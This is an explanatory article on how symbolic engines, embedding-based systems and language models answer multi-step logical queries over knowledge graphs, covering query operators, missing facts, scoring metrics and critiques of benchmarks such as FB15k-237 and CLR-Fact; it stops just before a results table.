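# How well large language models answer multi-step logical queries over structured knowledge, and what accuracy comparisons show

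## Structured knowledge, multi-step queries and three ways of answering them

A multi-step logical query is a request for every entity that satisfies several linked conditions, or for the number of such entities. One example is "Which actors in film A did not act in film B?" Structured knowledge means facts stored in a fixed format that a program can look up. Three kinds of system answer such queries. A symbolic engine, such as a graph database, executes a formal query exactly over the facts it stores. An embedding-based system is a trained model that represents entities and queries as vectors or regions and ranks all entities as possible answers. A large language model, trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, generates its answer in words. Since 2023, researchers have tested language models on benchmarks built for embedding-based systems. The resulting comparisons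 are harder to interpret than they appear, because the systems often perform different tasks that go by the same name.

### Triples, graphs and tables

A knowledge graph is a set of triples. Each triple states one fact in the form (head entity, relation, tail entity), such as (Ada, acted in, A). Drawing each entity as a point and each triple as a labelled arrow turns the set into a graph in the ordinary sense. The tail may also be a number, a date or a piece of text. The survey *Neural Graph Reasoning* (Ren, Galkin and colleagues, 2023) calls such a value a literal and gives the example (Cambridge, established, 1209).

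Three people and two films are enough to show every operation that matters here. Ada, Ben and Cara acted in film A. Ada both acted in and directed film B, Ben directed B without acting in it, and Cara has no link to B at all. With the birth years this makes nine triples, which also fit in a table:

| Person | Born | Acted in | Directed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1970 | A, B | B |
| Ben | 1980 | A | B |
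| Cara | 1985 | A | |

The table and the graph hold the same facts, but a program reaches them differently. A relational database keeps facts in tables with a rigid layout and has to join tables to answer a question that spans several relations. A graph database follows the links from entity to entity, which Ren and colleagues describe as more efficient for queries with many steps. The table also has an empty cell where Cara's directing credits would go, while the graph has nothing to mark their absence.

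### The operators

Logicians write a triple as a formula that is either true or false. For example, acted(Ada, A) is true and acted(Cara, B) is false. A query replaces an entity with a variable, and its answer set contains every entity that makes the formula true. So "V? : acted(V?, A)" has the answer set {Ada, Ben, Cara}.

**Projection** is the step from a set of entities to all entities linked to them by a given relation. Ren and Leskovec (2020), in *Beta Embeddings for Multi-Hop Logical Reasoning in Knowledge Graphs*, define it for a set S and a relation r as the set of all v′ for which r(v, v′) is true for at least one v in S. A program can follow a relation backwards too, from a film to its actors. Chaining two projections answers "which films did the actors in A direct?":

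V? . ∃V : acted(V, A) ∧ directed(V, V?)

The sign ∃ means "there is some" and ∧ means "and". Following links back from A gives {Ada, Ben, Cara}, and following "directed" links forward from those three gives {B}. Cara has no "directed" link and so adds nothing to the answer. Ada and Ben both lead to B, which appears only once because the answer is a set.

**Intersection** keeps the entities that meet every condition. The query "Who acted in A and directed B?" is written acted(V?, A) ∧ directed(V?, B), and its answer is {Ada, Ben, Cara} ∩ {Ada, Ben} = {Ada, Ben}.

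**Union** keeps the entities that meet at least one condition. "Who acted in B or directed it?" is written acted(V?, B) ∨ directed(V?, B), and {Ada} ∪ {Ada, Ben} = {Ada, Ben}. Logical "or" is inclusive, so the answer includes Ada even though she did both.

**Negation** takes the complement of a set, which is every entity outside it. The complement of "acted in B" is everything except Ada: {Ben, Cara, A, B}. It includes the two films because they did not act in B either. Such a set is useless on its own, so a negated condition normally stands beside a positive one. "Who acted in A but not in B?" is acted(V?, A) ∧ ¬acted(V?, B), and {Ada, Ben, Cara} ∩ {Ben, Cara, A, B} = {Ben, Cara}. Ben belongs in the answer even though he has another link to B, because the query excludes only those who acted in it.

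Ren and Leskovec leave union out of their list of operators because De Morgan's laws let them build it from intersection and complement. For example, the union of {Ada} and {Ada, Ben} on the film graph can be found from their complements, {Ben, Cara, A, B} and {Cara, A, B}. The intersection of these complements is {Cara, A, B}, and the complement of that is {Ada, Ben}.

**Counting** returns the size of an answer set. For example, the number of people who acted in A but not in B is 2. Counting can also be combined with conditions on literals, so a query can count the actors in A who were born before 1982, which gives 2 (Ada and Ben). Duplicates are a common source of error. SPARQL, a standard query language for knowledge graphs, keeps duplicate results unless the query contains the word DISTINCT, as Ren and colleagues point out. Without DISTINCT, a count of the people who acted in or directed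 B could include Ada twice and give 3 instead of 2.

Real queries combine these steps. Ren and Leskovec give the example of finding the presidents of European countries that have never hosted the World Cup. The computation projects from Europe to its countries. Separately, it projects from the World Cup to the countries that have hosted it and takes the complement of that set. It then intersects the two results and projects from the remaining countries to their presidents.

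### The shorthand for query types

Researchers name the shape of a query with letters: p for projection, i for intersection, u for union and n for negation. A number shows how many links a chain has or how many branches are combined, so 3p is a chain of three relations and 3i is an intersection of three conditions. The letters follow the order of execution, so ip is an intersection followed by a projection, and pi is a two-step chain whose result is then intersected with another condition.

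Most benchmarks use the same 14 types. According to Ren and colleagues, Hamilton and colleagues introduced the seven with projection and intersection in 2018, a 2020 system called Query2Box added the two with union, and Ren and Leskovec added the five with negation. All 14 have an instance in the film graph:

| Type | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1p | Who acted in A? | Ada, Ben, Cara |
| 2p | Which films did actors in A direct? | B |
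| 3p | Who acted in films that actors in A directed? | Ada |
| 2i | Who acted in A and directed B? | Ada, Ben |
| 3i | Who acted in A, acted in B and directed B? | Ada |
| ip | In which films did people act who acted in A and directed B? | A, B |
| pi | Who acted in a film that Ben directed, and also acted in A? | Ada |
| 2u | Who acted in B or directed it? | Ada, Ben |
| up | In which films did people act who acted in B or directed it? | A, B |
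| 2in | Who acted in A but not in B? | Ben, Cara |
| 3in | Who acted in A and directed B but did not act in B? | Ben |
| inp | Which films did people direct who acted in A but not in B? | B |
| pin | Who acted in some film with Ada in it, but did not direct B? | Cara |
| pni | Who acted in A, but in no film that Ben directed? | Ben, Cara |

The names of the query types vary slightly between papers. *Is Complex Query Answering Really Complex?* (Gregucci, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses 2i1p, 1p2i and 2u1p for ip, pi and up, to show the number of steps. The 14 types also leave out many kinds of query. None of them involves counting, and *Efficient and Scalable Neural Symbolic Search for Knowledge Graph Complex Query Answering* (2025) describes a later benchmark that adds cyclic queries, in which the conditions form a loop among unknown entities.

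### What a missing triple means

Every answer in the table depends on the assumption that the nine triples include all the facts. That is true of a toy example but of almost no other graph. Ren and colleagues collect figures showing how much is missing from real graphs. In Freebase, a large collaborative graph from which several benchmarks come, 93.8% of people had no place of birth and 78.5% had no nationality. In Wikidata, about half of all artists had no date of birth, and only 0.4% of known buildings had a height.

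Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, attribute missing facts to gaps in the sources, documents that neither programs nor people can access, extraction software that overlooks statements (the best models found 75% of the relations in one popular test), and editors' limited time. They measure a graph's completeness by its recall, which is the number of recorded facts that match a pattern divided by the number an ideal, complete graph would hold. In their running example, the graph lists two of Marie Curie's 37 awards, a recall of about 5.4%. Usually nobody knows the denominator. For example, a large web-based graph may list winners of the Nobel Prize in Physics without indicating whether it includes all of them.

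When a triple is absent, a system can treat the fact as false (the *closed-world* reading) or as unknown (the *open-world* reading). The closed-world reading suits a payroll database, where every employee is on file. Razniewski and colleagues note that most web-scale graphs operate under the open-world reading.

For queries with negation, the choice between the closed-world and open-world readings can change the answer completely. The closed-world answer to the earlier question "who acted in A but not in B?" is {Ben, Cara}, but the open-world answer is the empty set, because either of them might have had an unrecorded part in B. The same happens in larger graphs. Razniewski and colleagues show that a query for Nobel Peace Prize winners who are not US citizens must also return nothing, since the graph could be missing a US citizenship for any of them. A strict open-world reading never permits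 the answer "no", whereas the closed-world reading permits it far too often.

The partial completeness assumption is a compromise that treats a list as complete once it has at least one entry. Ben and Cara each have an acting credit, so a system can conclude that neither acted in B. Cara has no directing credit, so whether she directed B remains unknown. Razniewski and colleagues report that the assumption often holds in practice, but it is a rule of thumb and does not identify which lists are complete.

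Missing facts also affect different operators in different ways. Suppose Cara did act in B but the triple is missing. The query "who acted in B?" then returns only Ada, which is incomplete but contains no error. "Who acted in A but not in B?" returns Cara, which is wrong. A missing triple can only remove answers from queries that use projection, intersection and union, but it can add false answers to queries that use negation, which Ren and colleagues call false positives. Counts can therefore be too low or too high. In this example, the graph would give one actor in B instead of two, and two people who acted in A but not in B instead of one. A count is trustworthy only where somebody vouches that the list is complete, as the film database IMDb does for some casts.

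### Three tasks under one name

In this literature, "reasoning" refers to at least three tasks, and treating a score on one as evidence about another causes much confusion.

When a system *executes a query over given facts*, it has all nine triples and must apply the operators correctly. Gregucci and colleagues observe that if the graph is complete, answering a query only requires matching its pattern against the graph. Knowledge of cinema doesn't help. A wrong answer means the system misread the query, misread the facts or misapplied an operator.

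*Recalling facts and combining them.* The system gets only the question. *CLR-Fact* (2024) tests language models this way. Its natural-language questions come from a knowledge graph, and the reference answer is the set of entities that the operations yield on that graph. Failure is harder to interpret because missing knowledge and faulty logic can produce the same score. A model that leaves Ben out of "acted in A but not in B" may never have learned that he was in A, or it may know his whole career but have wrongly excluded him because he directed B.

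*Predicting missing facts.* Link prediction means guessing a true triple that is missing from the graph, and a multi-step query may need several such guesses. Benchmark builders create the gaps by hiding some of the triples. If they hide (Ben, directed, B) and the query asks who acted in A and directed B, the stored links still lead to Ada, who is an *easy answer*. Ben becomes a *hard answer*, meaning a correct answer that a system can reach only by predicting at least one missing link. Ren and colleagues use the example of finding the universities of Turing Award winners in deep learning. The stored links in their graph lead only to the University of Toronto, and a system has to infer missing links to find the Université de Montréal and New York University.

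A system cannot deduce Ben from the remaining eight triples. It has to infer him statistically, for instance from the fact that people with a certain pattern of credits tend to direct. The standard benchmarks nonetheless score only hard answers, so a database that executes every query correctly finds none of the answers they score.

Each kind of system is suited to different work. A symbolic engine is built to execute queries that the user writes in a formal language such as SPARQL, which has COUNT for counting and FILTER NOT EXISTS or MINUS for negation. The result is exact with respect to the stored facts, so if it is wrong about the world, either the facts or the query was wrong.

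An embedding-based system is built to predict answers, often using a model like the neural link predictor in *Complex Query Answering with Neural Link Predictors* (Arakelyan, Daza and colleagues, 2020). Such a model represents entities as vectors and scores how likely any triple is to be true, whether or not it is stored. The system outputs a ranking of all entities from the most to the least plausible answer, with no cutoff between answers and non-answers.

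A language model can use any of the three methods, answering from memory, working from triples in its prompt, or writing a query for an engine to run. Choudhary and Reddy (2023), in *Complex Logical Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs using Large Language Models*, put part of the graph into the prompt and replaced all names with ID codes, so that the model had to work from the triples rather than from what it remembered about the entities. When the names are left in, a correct answer may come partly from memory.

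### The scores

Some systems return a ranking and others return a set, so researchers use two kinds of scores. Q is the set of test queries, E is the set of reference answers to one query, and R is the set of answers a system returned.

*Mean reciprocal rank (MRR)* is the average of 1 divided by the rank given to each correct answer. Gregucci and colleagues average first over the answers to a query and then over the queries:

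MRR = (1/|Q|) · Σ over queries [ (1/|E|) · Σ over answers t in E of 1/rank(t) ]

Papers often multiply the result by 100 and report it as a percentage. *Hits@k* is the share of correct answers ranked among the first k. Its formula replaces 1/rank(t) with 1 if rank(t) ≤ k and 0 otherwise. For both scores, Ren and Leskovec rank each correct answer only against entities that are not answers, so that correct answers do not push one another down the list.

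*Precision@10* suits a system that names its answers in order:

Precision@10 = (correct entities among the first ten named) / 10

For unordered sets, *exact match* is 1 if R = E and 0 otherwise. On a counting query it just checks the number. *F1* gives partial credit by combining precision, the share of returned answers that are correct, with recall, the share of correct answers that the system returned (the recall of an answer, not of the graph):

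precision = |R ∩ E| / |R|, recall = |R ∩ E| / |E|

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall) = 2 · |R ∩ E| / (|R| + |E|)

Suppose a system answers "who acted in A but not in B?" over the nine given triples, with the reference set {Ben, Cara}, and ranks the entities Ben, Ada, Cara, A, B. Ben has rank 1. Cara has rank 2 because only wrong entities above her count, and Ada is the only one. The MRR is (1 + 1/2)/2 = 0.75, Hits@1 is 0.5 and Hits@3 is 1. Precision@10 is 2/10 = 0.2, the highest possible score for a query with two answers. If another system returns the set {Ben, Ada, Cara}, its precision is 2/3 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.8, but its exact match is 0. Both systems make the same mistake about Ada, which leaves the first system's Hits@3 and Precision@10 at their maximum but reduces the second system's exact match to 0.

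## How embedding-based systems answer queries, and what their benchmarks test

A score such as MRR measures different things depending on how the system ranks answers and how many missing links it must predict to reach each test answer. That number is much smaller than the query types suggest.

The most direct way to answer a query on an incomplete graph is to estimate how likely every possible triple is and then try every combination of intermediate entities. Hamilton, Bajaj and colleagues (2018) point out in *Embedding Logical Queries on Knowledge Graphs* that the computation can grow exponentially with the number of unknown entities in the query. Their system, GQE (graph query embeddings), avoids this growth by turning the query into a vector.

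### Queries as points, boxes and distributions

GQE represents each entity as a vector. To answer "In which films did people act who acted in A and directed B?", it starts from the vectors for A and B. Each relation has its own matrix R, and a projection multiplies the current vector q by that matrix:

q′ = R · q

Multiplying A's vector by the matrix for the inverse of "acted in" gives a vector that represents the actors in A. Multiplying B's vector by the matrix for the inverse of "directed" gives a vector for the directors of B. To represent the people in both groups, the intersection operator passes each vector through a small neural network, takes the mean or the minimum of the outputs in each dimension, and multiplies the result by another matrix. One more projection gives a vector for these people's films. GQE then ranks all entities by the cosine of the angle between their vectors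 and this final query vector.

Training adjusts the vectors and matrices together, using queries whose answers follow from stored triples. GQE doesn't look up triples when it answers a query, so it can still return answers when a triple is missing. Entities with similar links tend to get similar vectors, so an entity can rank highly because it resembles the known answers.

The drawback is that stored facts become approximate too. Hamilton and colleagues prove that GQE can reproduce every answer that follows from the stored triples, but the proof needs vectors with about as many dimensions as the graph has entities, while working systems use a few hundred. *Logic Embeddings for Complex Query Answering* (2021), which presents a later system of this kind, includes a separate test of logical entailment. It uses queries without missing links to check how faithfully a system deduces what the stored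 triples imply.

A single point also represents a set of answers poorly. In *Query2box*, Ren, Hu and Leskovec (2020) found that 1p test queries on FB15k-237, a benchmark graph drawn from Freebase, had 13 answers on average, while 2p queries had 131 and ip queries had 594. Their system replaces the point with a box, which has a centre and an offset (the distance from the centre to the side in each dimension). Entities remain points, and ideally the box for a query contains exactly the points of its answers.

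A query starts from a box of size zero around the entity it names. Projection adds the relation's own centre and offset to those of the box, which moves the box and can only enlarge it. Intersection puts the new centre at a weighted average of the old centres, takes the smallest offset in each dimension and shrinks it further. Query2box then ranks entities by their distance from the final box:

distance = (distance outside the box) + 0.2 · (distance inside the box)

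In one dimension, a box with centre 3 and offset 1 covers the numbers from 2 to 4. An entity at 3.5 is inside the box, half a unit from the centre, so its distance is 0.2 · 0.5 = 0.1. An entity at 5 is one unit outside the box, and the distance from the edge to the centre adds 0.2 · 1, for a total of 1.2. Because distance inside the box is weighted by only 0.2, all points inside it count as close.

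Unions are harder because the union of two boxes is generally not a box. Ren, Hu and Leskovec prove that a system of this type would need roughly one dimension per entity to represent every possible union. They instead rewrite the query so that the union comes last. For example, "Which films have a cast member who acted in or directed B?" becomes two queries, one about the people who acted in B and one about those who directed it. An entity's distance to the full query is then its distance to the nearer of the two resulting boxes.

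On FB15k-237, Query2box reached an average Hits@3 of 0.268, compared with 0.228 for a version of GQE that adds a vector for each relation instead of multiplying by a matrix. Doubling GQE's dimensions, which gave both systems the same number of parameters, raised its score only to 0.230. A simplified Query2box did better when its training included multi-step queries, scoring 0.249 when trained on five query types and 0.219 when trained on single links alone.

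Neither system can express negation, because everything outside a point or a box is not itself a point or a box. Ren and Leskovec solved this in BetaE by representing entities and queries as lists of Beta distributions. A Beta distribution spreads probability over the numbers between 0 and 1, and two positive parameters, α and β, set its shape. As *Approximate Answering of Graph Queries* (2023) explains, BetaE negates a query by taking reciprocals:

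(α, β) → (1/α, 1/β)

With α = β = 2, the distribution has a hump in the middle. Negation takes the reciprocals, α = β = ½, which give a dip in the middle and peaks at both ends, so regions of high and low density swap. Negating twice restores the original. BetaE computes intersections as a weighted product of the distributions and projections with a neural network.

This operation only resembles logical negation. In logic, the more firmly an entity belongs to a set, the less it should belong to the complement. *Fuzzy Logic Based Logical Query Answering on Knowledge Graphs* (2021) gives a case in which BetaE violates this rule. A flat distribution, with α = β = 1, is its own negation, so a query with that representation and its negation would produce the same ranking of entities.

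### Predicting each link separately

Continuous Query Decomposition (CQD), the system of Arakelyan and colleagues, has no vector for the query as a whole. It takes a link predictor trained on single triples, scores each link in the query separately and combines the scores with a t-norm. A t-norm is a function that extends "and" from true and false to degrees of truth between 0 and 1. Two common choices are the product and the minimum. Fei, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Scalable Symbolic Search Framework for Complex Logical Queries*, give the operators that go with the product, where a and b are the scores of two conditions:

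a and b = a · b
a or b = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)
not a = 1 − a

Suppose the query is "Which films did the actors in A direct?" and the graph is missing every triple needed to answer it. The link predictor gives 0.8 to "Ben acted in A" and 0.5 to "Ben directed C". It gives 0.6 to "Cara acted in A" and 0.9 to "Cara directed D". The path through Ben scores 0.8 · 0.5 = 0.40 and the path through Cara scores 0.6 · 0.9 = 0.54, so film D ranks above film C. If several paths lead to the same film, CQD uses the highest score.

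Trying every intermediate entity would take too long on a large graph, so CQD keeps only the k highest-scoring entities after each intermediate step, a procedure called beam search (Abbasi and Heindorf, 2025, *CQD-SHAP*). With k = 1 in the example, CQD would keep Ben after the first link and drop Cara, so it would never find the better path.

Two later systems keep a score for every entity at every step. These scores form a fuzzy set, which an entity can belong to partially. Suppose the query is "Who acted in A but not in B?", and Ada, Ben and Cara score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 for acting in A, and 1, 0.3 and 0.1 for acting in B. Negation subtracts each B score from 1, which gives 0, 0.7 and 0.9. Multiplying these by the A scores gives 0 for Ada, 0.56 for Ben and 0.54 for Cara.

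GNN-QE (2022) computes the projections between fuzzy sets with a graph neural network, a model that passes information along the links of a graph. QTO (2023) uses a link predictor, as CQD does, but stores the score of every possible triple in advance, about 50 billion scores for FB15k-237. According to Gregucci and colleagues, QTO also adjusts the predictor's scores, passes scores forwards and backwards through the query, and gives every stored triple the maximum score of 1. QTO therefore looks up the links that exist and predicts only the rest, which makes it partly a symbolic engine. How much the lookup helps depends on how many links in a test query are missing.

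### How hiding links produces test queries

FB15k-237 contains 310,079 triples that link 14,505 entities by 237 relations. Of these triples, 272,115 are for training, 17,526 for validation (tuning the system) and 20,438 for testing. The other standard graph, NELL995, has 142,804 triples and 63,361 entities, and comes from NELL, a program that extracts facts from web pages. Ren, Hu and Leskovec pooled the NELL995 triples and drew new validation and test sets at random, each about a tenth of the whole.

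The benchmark program generates each query backwards. It picks a random entity as the answer, then a random relation that leads to it, then a random entity at the other end of that relation, and continues until it has filled in the whole query type. It discards degenerate queries, such as those that follow a relation and immediately return along it. A symbolic engine then runs the query forwards, once on the graph without the test triples and once on the graph with them. The second run produces the answer key, and the answers missing from the first run are the hard answers.

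This procedure guarantees that at least one link behind each hard answer is missing, but not that all of them are. Test triples make up about 6.6% of FB15k-237. If each link independently had a 6.6% chance of being hidden, about 93% of the three-link paths with any hidden link would have exactly one, and fewer than 0.2% would have three. The benchmark's random split comes from link prediction, where this problem does not arise because each question concerns a single triple.

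### Most hard answers need one predicted link

Gregucci and colleagues measured the actual shares. For each pair of a query and a hard answer, they built a reasoning tree of the links that lead from the entities named in the query to the answer, arranged in the query's shape. They marked each link as stored or missing. If several trees led to the same answer, they chose the one with the fewest missing links. A pair is a *partial-inference pair* if its tree has both stored and missing links, and a *full-inference pair* if every link is missing.

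One of their queries, an ip query with three links, asks for actors in a film that was shot in New York City and released on Blu-ray. Kirsten Dunst is an answer through *Spider-Man 2*, with only one link missing from the graph. Kyle Chandler is an answer through *King Kong*, with two links missing, because the graph stores his role but neither fact about the film. Andy Serkis is an answer through the same film, but all three of his links are missing. The benchmark treats the three answers as equally hard.

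Dunst's case is by far the most common. The table shows the percentage of pairs that need one predicted link, several but not all, or all of them:

| Query type | One: FB15k-237 | One: NELL995 | Several: FB15k-237 | Several: NELL995 | All: FB15k-237 | All: NELL995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2p | 98.1 | 97.6 | – | – | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 3p | 97.2 | 95.6 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2i | 96.0 | 94.0 | – | – | 4.0 | 6.0 |
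| 3i | 91.6 | 87.4 | 8.2 | 12.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| pi | 86.8 | 49.5 | 13.0 | 49.6 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| ip | 96.7 | 96.2 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| up | 98.3 | 98.5 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

On FB15k-237, between 86.8% and 98.3% of the pairs need only one predicted link, depending on the query type. For ip queries (2i1p in the notation of Gregucci and colleagues), 96.7% of pairs reduce to a single link prediction, 1.8% to a 2p query and 1.4% to a 2i query. Only 0.1% require predicting all three links in the query. The table leaves out 2u queries because predicting either of their two links is enough by definition.

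Queries with negation follow the same pattern. Gregucci and colleagues count only the links in the positive conditions and find that 95.4% of the 3in pairs on FB15k-237 have at least one stored link. Stored triples also affect the negated conditions, but each system treats negation differently, so the effect on scores is less clear.

The easy pairs determine the published averages. On 3i queries over FB15k-237, GNN-QE has an MRR of 54.1 overall, 56.0 on pairs with one missing link, and 5.2 on pairs with three (all MRR figures from here on are percentages). On ip queries, QTO scores 24.7 overall, 25.3 on one-link pairs, and 8.1 on full-inference pairs. The full-inference figures are noisy because such pairs are so rare, and occasionally one is higher than the figure for an easier group. But noise alone can't explain a drop from 56 to 5, and the same pattern appears across systems.

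To find out how much the stored links contribute, Gregucci and colleagues changed only how CQD scores links. Their version, CQD-Hybrid, scales the link predictor's scores to between 0 and 0.9 and gives every stored training triple a score of 1. It scored higher than CQD in 13 of 14 comparisons (seven query types on two graphs), and in nine of them it also beat every other system that does not look up stored links. On ip queries over FB15k-237, the MRR rose from 20.7 to 24.0.

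The gain comes from the partial-inference pairs. On full-inference 2i pairs, where every link to the right answer is missing, CQD-Hybrid scored 3.8 and plain CQD 7.3. Preferring stored links gives a higher rank to entities that the graph already connects to part of the query, and the right answer has no such connection in these pairs. Looking up triples therefore improved the overall score but made the system worse at inferring answers from missing links, which the benchmark was supposed to measure.

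Abbasi and Heindorf use Shapley values to measure how much predicting each link of a query, rather than looking it up, raises the rank of a single answer. A reasoning tree doesn't show this, only which links are missing. They run each link either with CQD's predictor or as a plain lookup, and record the answer's rank for every combination. Suppose an answer to a 2p query ranks 1,000th with two lookups, 600th if CQD predicts only the first link, 900th if it predicts only the second, and 10th if it predicts both. Predicting the first link gains 400 places when the second is a lookup and 890 when it is a prediction, so the first link's Shapley value is the average, 645. The same calculation gives 345 for the second link, and the two values add up to the total gain of 990 places.

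Union queries score low for a different reason. A 2u query should be about as easy as a 1p query, since one link is enough, yet on FB15k-237 GNN-QE scores 42.8 on 1p and only 16.2 on 2u. Gregucci and colleagues attribute the gap to answers for which one of the two links does not exist even in the full graph. In the film example, Ben is an answer to "Who acted in B or directed it?" because he directed B, but the full graph has no triple linking him to B as an actor. Removing such answers raises GNN-QE's 2u score to 40.7.

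Their conclusion that the difficulty of unions was an artefact goes somewhat too far. Ben is a correct answer because "or" requires only one of the conditions. The filter keeps only answers that meet both conditions, which a system has two chances to find. It removes the cases in which a system must rank an answer to one half of the query above every wrong answer it proposes for the other half, although this ranking is part of answering a union. The filtered scores also do not always match those for single links. For example, CQD scores 32.7 on the filtered 2u pairs and 46.7 on 1p.

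### The harder query sets

Gregucci and colleagues built new query sets, FB15k-237+H and NELL995+H, from the same graphs and hidden triples. For most query types, they sample equal numbers of query-answer pairs at each level of difficulty. The 3p set, for example, has 10,000 pairs each for one, two and three missing links. They also limit any one entity or relation to 20% of the pairs of a type, whereas the United States was a starting point in 30.1% of the old 3i queries on FB15k-237. They add two longer query types, 4p and 4i.

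Scores fall steeply. On FB15k-237, QTO's score drops from 54.6 to 10.1 on 3i queries, from 39.7 to 8.7 on 2i, from 16.6 to 4.9 on 2p and from 24.7 to 13.5 on ip. Its 1p score stays at 46.7 because the 1p queries are the same. QTO had the best score on most of the old query types, but no single system leads on most of the new ones. CLMPT leads on ip queries with 14.9, and CQD leads on 2i and 3i. CLMPT uses a transformer, the architecture familiar from language models, to combine information from neighbouring parts of the query.

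The mix of difficulties explains only part of the drop. Even on 3i pairs with one missing link, QTO falls from 56.4 to 40.0, so the newly sampled queries are also harder in other ways. The hardest pairs also count for more in the averages. QTO's new 3i score of 10.1 is close to its 8.2 on full-inference pairs, although a plain average over the three difficulty groups would be about 18. This is probably because the sets balance difficulty across pairs, while MRR averages over queries.

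Equal shares are useful for diagnosis, but they don't estimate what users of a real graph would face. A third set, ICEWS18+H, is closer to practice. It uses a graph of dated political events, with the earliest 80% of the triples for training and the latest 10% for testing, so a system has to predict later events from earlier ones. Splitting by time makes even single links (1p queries) much harder to predict than splitting at random. The best 1p score is 16.6 on ICEWS18+H, against 46.7 on FB15k-237 and 60.4 on NELL995.

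Each query in these sets has only one unknown. Fei and colleagues study queries with several, such as a search for pairs of people who transact with each other, one of whom has a record of fraud. If the correct pairs are (1, 3) and (2, 4), a system that ranks each position separately can rank 1 and 2 highest for the first position and 3 and 4 highest for the second, and still not rule out the wrong pair (1, 4). Their 2026 system ranks whole pairs or triplets, and they tested it on FB15k-237, NELL995 and an older Freebase graph.

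### A method that only counts paths

Low scores on the harder sets don't show how much of the remaining performance requires a trained model. *Counting Still Counts* (Brunink, Daza and colleagues, 2025) compares five systems with RELAX, a training-free method that loosens the query until it finds matches in the stored graph, then counts them.

Their example asks for the location of the baseball team that Aaron Judge plays for. The graph lacks both the triple that links Judge to the Yankees and the triple that places the Yankees in the USA. RELAX proceeds as follows:

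1. It replaces Judge with a variable, so that the query matches anyone who plays baseball for a team in some location. Five paths lead to the USA, five to Canada, three to Mexico, and one each to France and Spain.
2. It breaks ties by counting only the links of the last relation, "located in". The USA has 100 and Canada 80, so the USA moves ahead. France and Spain have 50 each and remain tied.
3. It breaks the remaining ties by counting incoming links of any kind. France has 500 and Spain 450.

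The final order is USA, Canada, Mexico, France, Spain. For 2i and 3i queries, RELAX counts each condition separately and multiplies the counts.

Once RELAX has replaced Judge with a variable, it gives every player the same ranked list of answers. It therefore measures how well a system can score by naming the most common answers to a type of question. The third step ignores the query, yet it raises the MRR on 2p queries over FB15k-237+H from 3.2 to 4.0.

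The table compares RELAX with three of the trained systems on the harder sets (MRR in percent):

| Query set | System | 1p | 2i | 3i | 2p | 3p | ip | pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15k-237+H | RELAX | 31.5 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| | GNN-QE | 42.8 | 6.0 | 8.8 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 9.9 | 5.6 |
| | CQD | 46.7 | 11.3 | 12.8 | 4.4 | 2.4 | 11.5 | 6.0 |
| | QTO | 46.7 | 8.7 | 10.1 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 13.5 | 6.1 |
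| NELL995+H | RELAX | 35.1 | 12.4 | 12.1 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 3.9 |
| | GNN-QE | 53.6 | 10.7 | 13.3 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 13.5 | 16.0 |
| | CQD | 60.4 | 18.5 | 19.6 | 9.6 | 4.2 | 22.6 | 18.9 |
| | QTO | 60.3 | 14.6 | 15.8 | 9.8 | 8.0 | 21.1 | 17.6 |
| ICEWS18+H | RELAX | 6.1 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| | GNN-QE | 12.2 | 16.1 | 26.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 19.1 |
| | CQD | 16.6 | 13.0 | 19.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 6.7 | 17.1 |
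| | QTO | 16.6 | 15.7 | 25.0 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 6.2 | 18.4 |

Brunink and colleagues conclude that trained systems do not consistently outperform RELAX. This is true of the five systems as a group, and ConE, which represents queries as cones, never beats RELAX on ICEWS18+H. But the conclusion does not fit QTO, which scores higher than RELAX in 20 of the 21 comparisons and 0.2 points lower in the other.

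The conclusion is better supported for chains of relations. RELAX matches or slightly outperforms most of the trained systems on 3p queries in FB15k-237+H, and all the scores are very low. A system that ranked every correct answer 25th would get an MRR of 4. Brunink and colleagues suggest that errors build up as a trained system passes its predictions from one link to the next.

The trained systems clearly outperform RELAX on single links and on pi and ip queries. Their largest lead is on intersections in ICEWS18+H, where GNN-QE scores 26.5 on 3i queries and RELAX scores 1.0. Much of that lead depends on stored links. According to Gregucci and colleagues, GNN-QE scores 58.5 on the 3i pairs with one missing link and 2.0 on those with three. RELAX replaces a particular entity with a variable and so cannot use that entity's stored links, which puts it at a disadvantage on partial-inference pairs.

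Systems with similar scores can give different answers. Brunink and colleagues compared the entities that RELAX and three trained systems ranked highest. On FB15k-237+H and NELL995+H, the overlap reached 60% to 80% for 1p queries when they compared long lists, but was much smaller for more complex query types. They then combined RELAX with QTO by choosing, for each query, whichever ranking had the higher MRR. On FB15k-237+H, this raised the 2p score from 5.3 to 7.1 and the 3p score from 3.8 to 5.6 (QTO's own scores differ slightly from those in the main comparison).

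They take these gains as evidence that the two methods capture complementary patterns. The test only weakly supports that claim, because it uses the correct answers to choose the better of two rankings, which can never lower the score. Even two equally uninformed rankings would seem complementary. A usable combination would have to choose without seeing the answers, for example by relying on RELAX only when its counts leave few ties, which Brunink and colleagues propose for future work.

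## Language models answering from memory

In the closed-book setting, a language model gets a question made from a graph but none of the graph's facts, so it must answer using what it learned from its training text.

### The design of CLR-Fact

The main early study of this setting is *CLR-Fact* (2024). Its questions come from FB15k-237 and PrimeKG, a biomedical graph that combines 20 sources on drugs, genes, diseases and related subjects. Each graph has 100 questions for each of 26 query types, or 5,200 in total. The types are 13 of the standard 14 (all except 3in) and 13 others that are mostly longer or mix more operators. A program samples each query backwards from a random answer, as in the standard benchmarks, then uses templates to turn it into an English question.

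The study tested eight models, from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o, with two solved examples in each prompt. Each model had to give ten names per question, and the study scored the answers by precision@10, using a string-matching program to allow for small differences in spelling. GPT-4o had the highest average on both graphs, at 32.25% on FB15k-237 and 18.02% on PrimeKG. Llama 2 7B had the lowest, at 11.57% and 3.11%.

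The table gives precision@10, in percent, for three of the models. It groups the questions first by the last operation in the query and then by depth, the longest run of consecutive projections.

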